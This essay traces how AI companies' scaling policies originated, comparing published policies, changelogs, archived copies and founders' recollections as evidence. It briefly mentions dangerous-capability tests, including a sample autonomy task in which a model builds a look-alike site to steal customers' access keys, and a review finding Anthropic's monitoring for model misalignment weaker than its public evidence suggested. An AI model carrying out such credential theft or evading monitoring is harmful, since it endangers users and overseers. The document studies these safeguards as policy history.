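# Sources for reconstructing how AI lab safety policies originated internally

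## Scaling policies and the competing accounts of their origin

A scaling policy is a company's published set of rules that ties developing or releasing stronger AI models to tests of their capabilities and to safeguards the company must have ready. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, followed by OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that December and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. No law required these policies. Company founders, outside advisers and government ministers have all since claimed or been given credit for them, and most of the evidence comes from people with a stake in who gets the credit.

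The policies rest on if-then commitments. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, gives the general form: if a model has capability X, its developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay release or further development until it does. Karnofsky's main example is a model that could coach a user through making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. The user has a college education, no special expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and the coaching would give them, say, a better than one-in-ten chance of success. The developer may offer such a model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting the advice. It must also keep the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) where terrorists would be very unlikely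 to reach them, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model, or even store it. In practice, that probably means pausing development once tests show a model nearing the threshold.

A commitment of this kind requires little beyond testing if the capability never arrives, which is much of its appeal. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR, a nonprofit evaluation group then called ARC Evals, aimed the idea both at people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and at people who thought it too early to worry. Two executives at a company could therefore back the same policy for opposite reasons, so there may be no single company motive to find.

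The three companies' policies share a form but differ in detail. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's RSP (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Anthropic promised to pause scaling or delay release whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. "Scaling" here means any broad increase in capability, whether from more computing power or better algorithms. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), staff rate each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI may release a model only if it rates medium or lower with safeguards in place, and may develop it further only if it rates high or lower. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) calls DeepMind's equivalent thresholds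 "Critical Capability Levels". The Carnegie Endowment noted that DeepMind left itself to decide case by case which safeguards each level would require.

### The order of events

- 9 April 2018: OpenAI publishes its Charter. Among other things it promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. This is a conditional promise, with no tests attached.
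- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 21 July 2023: the White House announces voluntary safety commitments by leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic among them.
- 19 September 2023: Anthropic publishes its RSP. On the same day British ministers, in UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), give the dates of a coming AI summit at Bletchley Park.
- 26 September 2023: ARC Evals publishes its post on RSPs.
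- 27 October 2023: six companies publish outlines of their safety policies at the British government's request.
- 1 and 2 November 2023: the UK summit takes place.
- 17 November 2023: OpenAI's board fires its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returns within days.
- 18 December 2023: OpenAI publishes the Preparedness Framework, which Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) covered as that Monday's news.
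- 17 May 2024: Google DeepMind publishes the Frontier Safety Framework, days before a second AI summit, in Seoul.

The order of publication in this list is not a reliable guide to who influenced whom. ARC Evals published a week after Anthropic but did not copy it. When Anthropic (2023) announced its policy, it recognised ARC Evals' "leadership in originating and spearheading" the framework that inspired the policy.

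The attempt to remove Altman cannot have been the reason OpenAI started work on the Preparedness Framework, although the framework came out a month later. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness*, a post from late October, had already announced a Preparedness team under Aleksander Mądry, with a mission that included writing such a policy. By 6 December Mądry was telling US senators about the team's work on catastrophic risk, in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023). The crisis may still have changed the framework's contents or its release date.

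### Who gets the credit

One account credits the companies' founders and safety staff. In a discussion among Anthropic's founders, transcribed in *Anthropic leadership conversation*, Daniela Amodei attributed the RSP's "big ideas" to "Dario and Paul and Sam and Jared" and many others. Dario Amodei, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan are founders. "Paul" is probably Paul Christiano, who headed the research centre that ARC Evals belonged to. If so, even the founders' account credits an outsider.

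A second account puts the outside evaluators first: Christiano and ARC Evals worked out the scheme and persuaded companies to take it up.

In governments' account, the companies acted because officials asked. The responsible British minister, reporting to Parliament after the summit, claimed that "We secured the publication of the main AI companies' safety policies" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, 2023). The companies did publish the outlines of 27 October at the government's request, but that day's press release, UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, described responsible capability scaling (the official name for the idea) as something several firms were "already putting into action".

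Competition is the fourth candidate explanation. Anthropic hoped to start a "race to the top" in which rivals would match its safety rules. In the *Anthropic leadership conversation*, Jack Clark, another founder, recalled that other labs had "almost immediately" cloned Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, its group for testing dangerous capabilities, though this example concerns a team rather than a policy. Imitation also explains OpenAI's and DeepMind's policies better than Anthropic's, since Anthropic had no published scaling policy to imitate.

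In the last account, the policies resulted from growing public, press and government concern about AI in 2023, after ChatGPT, rather than from the work of any of these actors. On this view, companies needed to be seen doing something, and almost any respectable scheme would have been enough.

These accounts overlap more than their advocates tend to admit. ARC Evals wrote that it had been consulting "several parties" about responsible scaling, and its footnote refers to a California state senator, the British technology secretary and Anthropic. ARC Evals' idea may therefore also have reached the companies through the British government's request. Rising attention helps explain why the government made that request.

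### Five questions in place of one

"Who caused the policies?" runs together at least five questions, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. Who had the idea? Early drafts, letters and acknowledgements can answer this, provided they date from before the policies appeared.
2. Who decided to adopt it? That calls for board minutes, or testimony from people who were in the room.
3. Why at that date? Here a historian wants internal schedules, and a record of what outsiders asked for and on which day.
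4. Who shaped the wording? Successive drafts with comments on them would show it.
5. What kept the policy in force? The evidence lies in later decisions, such as revisions, delayed releases and staff assigned to the work.

Knowing who had the idea for scaling policies settles little about how Anthropic's policy originated. The best-attested point in this history is that the idea came from Christiano and ARC Evals. METR acknowledged Christiano for "much of the intellectual content and design", and Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with framing and language. Anthropic has also publicly attributed the idea to Christiano and ARC Evals.

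None of that shows who at Anthropic argued for or against adopting the policy. Anthropic disclosed that its board had formally approved it, but formal approval is the last step in a decision, and boards often approve what executives have already settled.

It is equally unclear why Anthropic published its RSP when it did. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its reply to the British government, Anthropic welcomed the government's support for the approach, said it would like every frontier developer to adopt such a policy, and added, "This motivated the publication of our" RSP. "This" could mean the government's advocacy or Anthropic's own wish to set an example. The government sent its request in September, at most eighteen days before the RSP came out. The RSP ran to more than twenty pages and included test procedures that Anthropic had developed in consultation with ARC Evals. A formal request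 could have sped up its publication, but it is hard to see how Anthropic could have developed the whole policy in response to one. Earlier, informal contacts between officials and the company might have had more influence, but only private records would show them.

Anthropic described its commitments as "in the spirit of" both the framework of Christiano and ARC Evals and emerging government proposals in the UK, EU and US. Many of the safeguards for its existing models overlapped with what it had promised the White House in July.

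Some of the people who shaped later versions of Anthropic's policy were not there at the start. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists six versions between September 2023 and April 2026. Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0, which dropped many of the earlier commitments. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, points out that he had not been at Anthropic when the company made those commitments. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company argued that it would fall behind if it slowed down to put safeguards in place while others did not. So competition, which is supposed to have spread these policies, also gave Anthropic a reason to loosen its own.

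Comparing the companies also shows that shared outside influences cannot alone explain why some adopted a policy and others did not, or why the adopters moved months apart. ARC Evals' proposal was public by late September 2023. Anthropic had already acted on it, but OpenAI took until December and DeepMind until the following May. The British request also went to Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, which replied, yet in September 2024 the Carnegie Endowment still named only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as industry leaders with relatively detailed frameworks. All six companies had been exposed to the same year of headlines. Part of the explanation must therefore lie inside the companies, in who worked there, what they already believed and what they had already built.

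OpenAI's (2023) update for the UK summit described a Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a panel run jointly with Microsoft that had to approve the release of any model above a certain capability threshold. The panel had already reviewed GPT-4, and OpenAI said it would use the lessons in designing the Preparedness Framework. It also noted that the DSB had some of the features people discussed as part of responsible scaling. The DSB was not a scaling policy, because it ruled only on whether to release a model, never on whether to train one. Still, its existence means that the idea for a scaling policy may have come from different people at OpenAI than at Anthropic.

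### What to ask of a source

The same questions apply to every source on this history, from a company announcement to a leaked e-mail: who made it, when and for whom, what they stood to gain or lose, and whether it is independent of the other sources.

It also matters who has handled a source since it was written. The text of OpenAI's summit update quoted above comes from AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, which labels it an unofficial copy and warns that footnotes and tables may be missing. The copy is dated 26 October 2023 and uses the name "Preparedness Framework" for the coming policy, whereas OpenAI's own blog post from the same week uses "Risk-Informed Development Policy". Both names may have been in use that week, or someone at OpenAI may have updated the summit text after settling on a name. The company did update the blog post, which now includes the winners of a contest announced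 in the same post. Anyone tracing who shaped the wording would need to know which explanation is right.

In a post dated 26 September 2023, ARC Evals explains that it meant RSPs as an opening move for companies already worried about safety, and had not "designed" them "for policymakers". This explanation is weaker evidence against the government account than the post's date suggests, because it was added a month later. METR disclosed in a footnote that it had edited the paragraph on 26 October, after readers worried that it seemed to be offering RSPs as a substitute for regulation. The original opening, preserved in *ARC Evals responsible scaling practices*, does not include the explanation.

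The audience for an account matters as much. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals when it announced its RSP to the public, and praised the British government when it replied to that government some weeks later. Neither text mentions the party named in the other. Both may be sincere, but each is a poor guide to how much the party it omits contributed.

The weight of a claim also depends on what the speaker stood to gain. A minister who has just hosted a summit will claim results whether or not the summit produced them, so the claim does little to favor one explanation over its rivals (its likelihood ratio is close to one). An admission against interest is stronger evidence. For example, Anthropic credited a small nonprofit with originating the framework, even though Anthropic wanted a reputation for leading on safety.

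Readers can easily forget to check whether sources are independent, because repetition feels like confirmation. *Responsible Scaling Policies* (elifland, 2023), a short entry on a discussion forum, says ARC Evals proposed the idea and Anthropic implemented a version of it. Transformer's *What would evidence based AI policy* credits METR, Christiano, Karnofsky and the UK government. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024) calls Anthropic's policy "the original example" of an RSP. None of these writers offers inside knowledge, and all could have drawn on the public statements of ARC Evals, Anthropic and the British government.

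Karnofsky is a harder case because three sources on his role would look independent in a bibliography but are not. One is a post by the nonprofit ARC Evals, which names him in its acknowledgements and comes from people he was working with. He wrote the other two himself, the Carnegie think tank's primer and *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), an essay from his time as an Anthropic employee. In the essay he defends Anthropic's revised policy and recalls helping to develop and pitch the idea in 2023.

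## What companies publish: policies, announcements and filings

Outsiders mostly cannot see how a company produces a policy before publishing it. Staff draft it, colleagues and perhaps outside advisers comment, lawyers check what it commits the company to, communications staff prepare the announcement, and executives or directors approve it. Only the finished text and its release date are certain to become public.

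The three companies disclosed different amounts about the steps before release. Anthropic said that its board had approved the RSP and that ARC Evals had advised on it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* ends with a list of the people who worked on it. OpenAI named no authors and did not state who had approved its document. None of the three described a legal review, though a company would probably consult a lawyer before promising to halt its main business. DeepMind's list includes Kent Walker, who heads Google's legal and policy work.

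The policies give more detail on how the companies planned to handle later changes. Under version 1.0 of the RSP, Anthropic's board had to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who choose some of the company's directors. At OpenAI, a team that wanted to change the Preparedness Framework had to send the proposed wording, with the evidence for and against it, to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff from across the company. The panel's chair forwarded the case to OpenAI's leadership for a decision, which the board could reverse.

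A historian can use rules like these to work out which documents should exist. If OpenAI's staff followed them, its files contain a written case for every later change, along with the objections to it. But the rules came with the first version, so they don't show how OpenAI produced that version.

### The "spirit" sentence

On the first page of version 1.0, Anthropic named two influences in the same sentence. It wrote that it had designed its commitments "in the spirit of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) framework being developed by" Christiano and ARC Evals, and it also cited "emerging government policy proposals on responsible AI development in the UK, EU, and US".

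Readers can quote the first half of that sentence to credit the evaluators or the second half to credit governments, because "as well as", which joins the halves, doesn't rank them by importance. "In the spirit of" is looser than "based on", and a company could use it for a scheme it had helped to design or one it had only read about.

The sentence does little to show whether ARC Evals persuaded Anthropic or Anthropic acted because it saw regulation coming, since it is about as likely in either case. If ARC Evals persuaded Anthropic and the government proposals made no difference, Anthropic would still have had reason to mention governments, because it wanted their approval. If Anthropic acted because it saw regulation coming, it would still have credited ARC Evals, whose staff had helped with the tests.

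Anthropic described ARC Evals' framework as "being developed" when its own policy came out, so it cannot have adopted a finished template. The two organizations must have worked from drafts or conversations. Anthropic also called government proposals "emerging" but didn't identify a particular one. In the next sentence, it thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration" and thanked no official or agency. This suggests that the evaluators had more influence on the wording than governments did, but it is much weaker evidence about why Anthropic wanted a policy at all.

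In the announcement, published the same day, Anthropic credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" the framework and called the group's expertise "instrumental" to the design of the company's tests. Anthropic did not name Christiano, and it left out the government proposals as an influence. Instead, it included policymakers among the readers it hoped to inspire. It also assured customers that the policy would not disrupt access to its model Claude, and compared the policy to the safety testing of cars and aircraft before they go on sale.

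Anthropic's stated reasons also differed by audience. Its October reply to the British government explained why it had *published* the policy. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, the company's chief executive explained why it had *developed* one, citing the "unique challenges around measuring AI risks" at a time when available computing power was growing eightfold a year. These reasons are compatible.

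### Tracing the parts

A policy can have several origins, so it helps to trace each provision of version 1.0 separately. Anthropic was often more specific about the source of a single provision than about the source of the whole policy.

| Part of version 1.0 | Source that Anthropic declared |
|---|---|
| AI Safety Levels | US biosafety levels, as a loose model |
| Tests for autonomous replication (a model copying itself and gathering resources) | Consultation with Christiano and ARC Evals |
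| Safeguards for releasing existing models | Substantial overlap with the July 2023 White House commitments |
| Security for model weights | A forthcoming report by Sella Nevo of the research organization RAND, Dan Lahav of Pattern Labs and others |
| Tests for help with biological weapons | Anthropic's own earlier testing, and outside biosecurity experts |
| The promise to pause | None of its own |

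Anthropic documented the sources of the policy's tests well. But the promise to pause, which is the policy's central commitment and its most striking part, is covered only by the general credit to ARC Evals' framework.

The document links to an ARC Evals report of 1 August 2023, so Anthropic must have finished the text after that day. The link accompanies a statement that Anthropic had already worked with ARC to test a model similar to Claude 2 for autonomous capabilities, so the two organizations were working together before the British government sent its request in September. However, their work on testing does not prove that they were already discussing a scaling policy.

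All three companies also published their policies before finishing them. Anthropic listed five sample tests of autonomy. One required the model to build a working imitation of Anthropic's service, at a mistyped web address, to steal customers' access keys. Anthropic called the five tests placeholders for what it would use "if we had to run one today". OpenAI labeled its framework "Beta" and included a sample scorecard with "X%" in place of results. DeepMind had not yet matched its capability thresholds to particular safeguards, and aimed to implement its framework by early 2025.

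So the companies chose their release dates for reasons other than completeness. *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a forum post from the time, expressed the hope that DeepMind had been rushing to publish before the Seoul summit the following week, but this was an outsider's guess. A summit would explain an unfinished document, but so would a rival's announcement or a sincere preference for publishing early and revising. Anthropic stated that last preference. It put off defining its higher safety levels and compared the work to "building the airplane while flying it".

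### What OpenAI and DeepMind acknowledged

OpenAI (2023) opened the Preparedness Framework by citing its "practical experience with iterative deployment", meaning the gradual release of models to learn from their use. It called the framework another way of meeting its commitments, which the White House had announced in July 2023. It also recognized "other organizations" for publishing Responsible Scaling Policies but did not name them. That phrase links to a post by ARC Evals, the only organization identified, and the link would be lost in a printed copy.

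OpenAI could have linked to Anthropic's policy, which was then three months old. But a company may well prefer to credit a nonprofit over a competitor, so OpenAI's choice of link is poor evidence of which one influenced it more.

The framework also leaves out the Deployment Safety Board, although OpenAI had presented the board in October as a source of lessons for the framework. In December OpenAI announced the new Safety Advisory Group without mentioning the earlier board, so someone who read only the December text would miss the precedent.

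The clause giving the board power to reverse leadership's decisions presents a similar difficulty. It could be a result of the November crisis, or it could equally have been in the text since October. Only a draft from before 17 November would settle the matter.

Google DeepMind gave much fuller acknowledgments, naming eight people who developed the framework, seven who led the work and 26 other contributors. It thanked METR for its expertise on "Responsible Capability Scaling", the British government's name for this kind of policy. A footnote cites the British government, METR, Anthropic and OpenAI. Readers could use these references to argue that the framework came from government influence, evaluators' influence or competition.

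The names also show whom to interview. Google DeepMind (2025) credited five people with developing the updated framework, and four of them (Lewis Ho, Rohin Shah, Celine Smith and Claudia van der Salm) had also developed the first version. Those four probably know more about its drafting than most of the people on the longer list. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, OpenAI thanks only unnamed "internal teams, external researchers and industry peers".

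Technical details can reveal unacknowledged borrowing. All three companies tied their testing schedules to "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in method. Anthropic promised tests at every fourfold increase and every three months. DeepMind aimed for every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). OpenAI's trigger was any increase of more than twofold. The shared measure suggests that the policy writers had been reading one another's work or talking, though each company seems to have done its own calculations, since the numbers differ.

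Similar vocabulary alone doesn't show that one company took an idea from another. DeepMind's "early warning evaluations" sound like Anthropic's tests for "warning signs", but DeepMind linked the idea to an earlier post of its own.

### What version history can date

By July 2026 Anthropic had published nine versions of the RSP. The changelog in version 3.4, together with comparisons of the texts, gives this sequence:

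| Version | Effective date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Made safeguards less prescriptive; downgraded the autonomy threshold; added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; moved regular testing from every three months to every six |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Added a threshold for help to state weapons programs; dropped the promise to define each level's tests one level ahead |
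| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excluded more kinds of insider from the threats that security had to stop |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite; separated Anthropic's own plans from recommendations to the industry |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarified the AI research threshold; stated that Anthropic remained free to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews |
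| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Narrowed the staff access to unredacted risk reports that the policy guarantees |

The changelog entry for version 1.0 is just "Initial version", which doesn't help explain the policy's origins. Later entries can reveal more about 2023 than the documents from that year. In the entry for version 2.0, Anthropic explained that its original autonomy threshold had been "motivated by an attempt to establish some threshold" while it learned more about the threats. ARC Evals had given its most specific help on autonomy. If the explanation is accurate, Anthropic included the threshold partly as a stopgap. But Anthropic wrote the explanation to justify downgrading the threshold, which is a reason for caution.

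Dates can also reveal coincidences that need explaining. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy removed some insiders from the threats that the next level of security, ASL-3, had to protect against. Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards that same month. It said the dangers in question did not warrant protection against those insiders. The timing is equally consistent with Anthropic loosening a requirement it was about to have to meet, and the published record does not show which explanation is correct.

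A company's own list of changes can omit important ones, so researchers need to compare the texts themselves. GovAI, a research organization, found that version 1.0 of Anthropic's safety policy let the company loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor close to causing a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 widened this exception, so that Anthropic might also lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic's list of the most notable changes in version 2.0 does not include this one. Anthropic has published marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, which were mostly small revisions, but not for the two major revisions, 2.0 and 3.0.

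Copies in web archives such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine show that a text was online by a certain date, and two copies with different wording show that the change happened between their dates. These copies matter because companies reuse web addresses. Version 1.0 gives one address for the policy's most recent version, so a citation from 2023 may now lead to a text from 2026. Third parties sometimes keep old texts too. The policy archive AGORA still holds the first framework that Google DeepMind (2024) published, labeled as defunct.

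The current version of a policy may omit references that help trace its origins. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) no longer uses the phrase "Responsible Capability Scaling". Its first footnote still cites the British government's paper, but now cites a newer METR page instead of METR's original 2023 post. Archives and changelogs don't cover the period before the first release, when the policies originated.

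### Anthropic's second account of its purpose

When Anthropic rewrote the RSP in February 2026, it also restated what the original had been for. Anthropic listed four hopes from 2023:

- The policy would force Anthropic itself to treat safeguards as requirements for training and launching models.
- Other companies would adopt similar policies.
- When a model reached a threshold, Anthropic would use the evidence to persuade companies and governments to act.
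- By the time the hardest safeguards became necessary, governments would help to provide them.

The 2023 texts confirm the first two. Anthropic wrote that its system "directly incentivizes us to solve the necessary safety issues", and it hoped for a race to the top. The other two are much harder to find. Neither the policy nor the announcement presents the thresholds as occasions for lobbying. For security against states, version 1.0 of the policy called for new research and years of planning, and did not mention waiting for government help.

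Anthropic may well have held these hopes in private. But they are the two it judged in 2026 to have gone badly, and it used their failure to explain why the policy had to change. Because they first appeared in print when the company needed to justify a reversal, they are weak evidence of what it wanted at the start.

Anthropic's later descriptions of its central promise were also softer. In 2023 Anthropic wrote "we commit to pause the scaling" or delay release when safeguards fell behind. In version 2.0 it still called the RSP "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. In the 2026 post, Anthropic wrote that the original policy had "stated that we should introduce a new and stricter set of safeguards", which replaced "commit" with "should" and left out the pause. Karnofsky was more direct and called the move away from implied pause commitments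 the biggest change to the policy.

Other parts of the retelling are more accurate. Anthropic says the earlier policy required safeguards "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". This description fits version 1.0 well. In a footnote to that version, Anthropic refused to excuse its own dangerous models on the ground that other companies had them too. The description fits version 2.2, the text Anthropic was replacing, less well because that version had a wider exception for competitors.

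Anthropic also claimed that its RSP had encouraged OpenAI and DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks "within a few months". The order of events is right, though DeepMind's framework came eight months later. There is modest evidence for the causal claim in DeepMind's case, since DeepMind cited Anthropic's policy alongside three other sources, but OpenAI's framework provides almost none. The 2026 post does not mention ARC Evals or Christiano, so a reader who started there would think the idea was Anthropic's own.

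### What companies leave out

Companies sometimes publish unwelcome facts about themselves. In October 2024 Anthropic reported several lapses from the first year of the RSP. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, such as having it reason step by step. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. The admissions are good evidence that staff were checking their work against the policy, which is relevant to what kept it in force, though Anthropic chose which lapses to describe.

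Anthropic makes similar choices with its Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models and which it has committed to publishing since version 3.0 of its safety policy. It allowed itself to redact them to comply with the law, to protect trade secrets or privacy, or for public safety. Even a careful reader could therefore misjudge the risk from a redacted report in which every statement is true.

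In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's best guess was that the report's claim was correct, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to be so dangerous, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

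Version 3.0 required such a review only when a Risk Report covered models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams and was redacted so heavily that outsiders could not judge its conclusions. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that its models did not yet require a review, though it was running pilots. The rules cover only Risk Reports, not the drafting papers from 2023.

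Fewer people are now guaranteed the access needed to point out such omissions, which leaves historians with fewer potential witnesses. Version 3.0 promised final, unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance, and Anthropic noted that employees would be able to raise concerns if the public version was misleading. Version 3.4 guarantees unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, with lightly redacted copies for the rest. Anthropic explained that some information was sensitive enough to need tighter control as the company grew.

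### When the law requires publication

In 2023 no statute specified the contents of a scaling policy, so each company chose its own wording, even if under political pressure. State laws now limit that choice. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

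Anthropic responded to its legal duties by handling them in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, and it calls the RSP voluntary. The RSP uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and leaves the statutory definitions to the compliance documents. Google DeepMind's main framework shows the law's influence more directly. In 2024 it called for involving outside parties "where appropriate". By April 2026 DeepMind had changed this to "Where required or appropriate", and it now cites Anthropic's SB 53 framework among its influences.

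Anthropic's voluntary and legally required disclosures overlap. GovAI noted that the information in the company's Risk Reports broadly matches the information expected under SB 53 in regular reports on catastrophic risk. A disclosure in a voluntary document may therefore be one the company would have had to make anyway. The possibility of a fine also gives a company more reason to be accurate and to avoid promising anything it might fail to deliver.

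SB 53 and the RAISE Act can't directly explain the policies of 2023, because the laws came later. Anthropic counts both among the effects of its RSP. The companies could still have acted in 2023 because they expected some law, but the texts of these two laws are not evidence of that.

Securities filings are written for investors. A company that misleads them about something important can face lawsuits and penalties, so its lawyers check these documents closely. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) took its headline figure from a filing Anthropic made in October 2026. The figure also matters for the RSP, which has a threshold for models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Writing most of the code is well short of that, but a company might present such a fact to investors as progress and to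 safety reviewers as a warning.

The financial details in such filings may matter more for this history. In version 1.0 of its RSP, Anthropic promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training". Companies that raise money from the public normally have to disclose their debts, spending commitments and main business risks. An outsider could use these disclosures to estimate whether Anthropic could ever have afforded a pause. That would be evidence about how seriously the company took the policy after adopting it, but a filing made three years after the first RSP can add little about who proposed it.

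### Dates, wording and credit

The published texts are most useful for establishing the latest date by which something had happened. By 19 September 2023, Anthropic's board had accepted a public promise to pause. By 18 December, OpenAI knew of ARC Evals' proposal, because it linked to the proposal, and by 17 May 2024, METR had advised DeepMind. Any of these influences could have begun much earlier. The texts are also the definitive source for what each company promised and whom it was willing to credit in public.

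Company publications contain almost nothing about internal disagreement. Anthropic did not report how its directors voted on the RSP, or whether anyone wanted a weaker or stronger policy. The 41 people DeepMind named could include some who argued against the framework and lost. Motives are even harder to determine, because a company that believed in its policy would have published much the same sentences as one that wanted to head off regulation.

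## Accounts by the people who designed the policies

Holden Karnofsky published his account of how scaling policies began on 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic released version 3.0 of its RSP. In the essay, which defends that version, he wrote that he had "collaborated with METR to develop and pitch" the basic idea in 2023. He gave three goals:

- Push companies to work urgently on safeguards. A company that has publicly called a model unsafe without certain protections will try hard to have them ready, if only to avoid embarrassment.
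- Try out practices that governments could later require. Regulators find it easier to demand a safeguard that several companies already use.
- Build agreement about the risks, by tying tests of AI models to specific threats.

He added that a substantial voluntary pause in AI development was not a core goal. He thought a few companies with a long lead might slow down somewhat, but this was "never a major part of the hope". He asked readers to treat this as his own thinking, not METR's.

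Karnofsky had pushed for the new version for about a year. His recollection of 2023 supports his case, because if nobody had ever counted on a pause, Anthropic gave up little by dropping its promise of one. Much of that recollection can be checked against what the people involved wrote in the autumn of 2023. Karnofsky's essay *We're Not Ready*, dated 27 October 2023, records what he thought at the time.

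### Who remembers the beginning

Dario Amodei dates the idea earlier. In a conversation among Anthropic's founders that the company released in late 2024, a colleague asked whose idea the RSP was, and Amodei said that he and Paul Christiano had first discussed it in late 2022. They initially considered a single cap, where a company would stop scaling until it had solved certain safety problems. That seemed strange because someone would later have to lift the cap, so they moved to a series of thresholds, each with its own tests and stricter protections. They then decided that a third party should develop the scheme, because companies would be less likely to adopt one from a competitor. Christiano "went off and designed it" while Anthropic worked on its own version. Amodei remembered writing at least one draft.

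Amodei also recalled that Anthropic announced its policy a month or two after Christiano announced the concept, but Anthropic published a week before ARC Evals. He may have been thinking of an earlier, private presentation, or he may have put the events in the order that best fitted a story in which a third party led the way. The error is small, but he made it little more than a year after the events, and he was well placed to know their order.

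His date for the first conversation matters more and is harder to check. If Amodei and Christiano talked in October, the idea came before ChatGPT and the 2023 rise in attention, but if they talked in December, ChatGPT could have prompted it. An e-mail or a calendar entry would show which month is right. Either way, they had the idea more than eight months before the British government asked companies for their policies.

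Amodei's reason for wanting a third party also makes Anthropic's 2023 tribute to ARC Evals weaker evidence than it first appeared. If Anthropic expected rivals to resist a competitor's idea, it stood to gain by crediting a small nonprofit, so the tribute was not an admission against interest. It may still be accurate.

In another interview from late 2024, Amodei called early-warning tests "the solution we came up with", in collaboration with METR and Christiano. In this version, Anthropic invented the tests with Christiano's help, whereas in the founders' conversation Christiano did most of the designing.

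Others at Anthropic have been less specific about the origin. In the *Anthropic leadership conversation*, Jared Kaplan mainly discussed how hard it had been to choose tests and thresholds. Jack Clark, who led Anthropic's policy team, described its work in early 2023 and said policymakers' interest had jumped since ChatGPT. The team was urging officials to measure and monitor AI systems, and spending a lot of time with NIST, the US standards agency. Clark did not mention thresholds or pauses. Either Anthropic was not yet pitching the idea to governments or he chose to leave it out.

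Paul Christiano described his own role modestly in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (October 2023), writing that he had recently been "refining this idea and advocating for it". METR credited him with much more than refinement. His wording is consistent with Amodei's account that the first version came out of a conversation between the two of them, but he may also have been playing down his work out of politeness.

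Beth Barnes, who ran ARC Evals, gave more detail in a comment under Christiano's post. She wrote that her group had "helped draft" the method Anthropic would use to draw out a model's full abilities. A model needed to succeed at a task only 10% of the time to pass it, and testers were to spend about $1,000 on computing for each task. Anyone with access to the drafts could check her claim. Her comment is a better guide to ARC Evals' influence than a general word like "instrumental", because she named a part of the policy and wrote within weeks of its publication.

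That same month, Evan Hubinger disclosed in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that he worked at Anthropic and had been involved in drafting its RSP. He argued that such policies were worth supporting but did not describe how Anthropic came to adopt one.

### What OpenAI's side adds

Staff at OpenAI had been working on half of the idea, tests for dangerous capabilities, before Amodei and Christiano's conversation. In comments on the *Anthropic leadership conversation*, a former member of an OpenAI team recalled that work on these tests began in the summer of 2022 at all three leading companies. This person thought the idea for the tests had come mostly from Barnes and Jade Leung, who were both on the team that spring. Another commenter remembered that Leung and a colleague proposed such tests in April, and that in June Barnes started the group that became METR.

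The first commenter also wondered whether Anthropic had the idea first and passed it on through Hubinger, who they believed had joined Anthropic a few months before. Someone pointed out that Hubinger had announced his move only in January 2023, and the commenter withdrew the suggestion. Without that dated announcement, later historians could easily have repeated a wrong guess from a well-placed witness.

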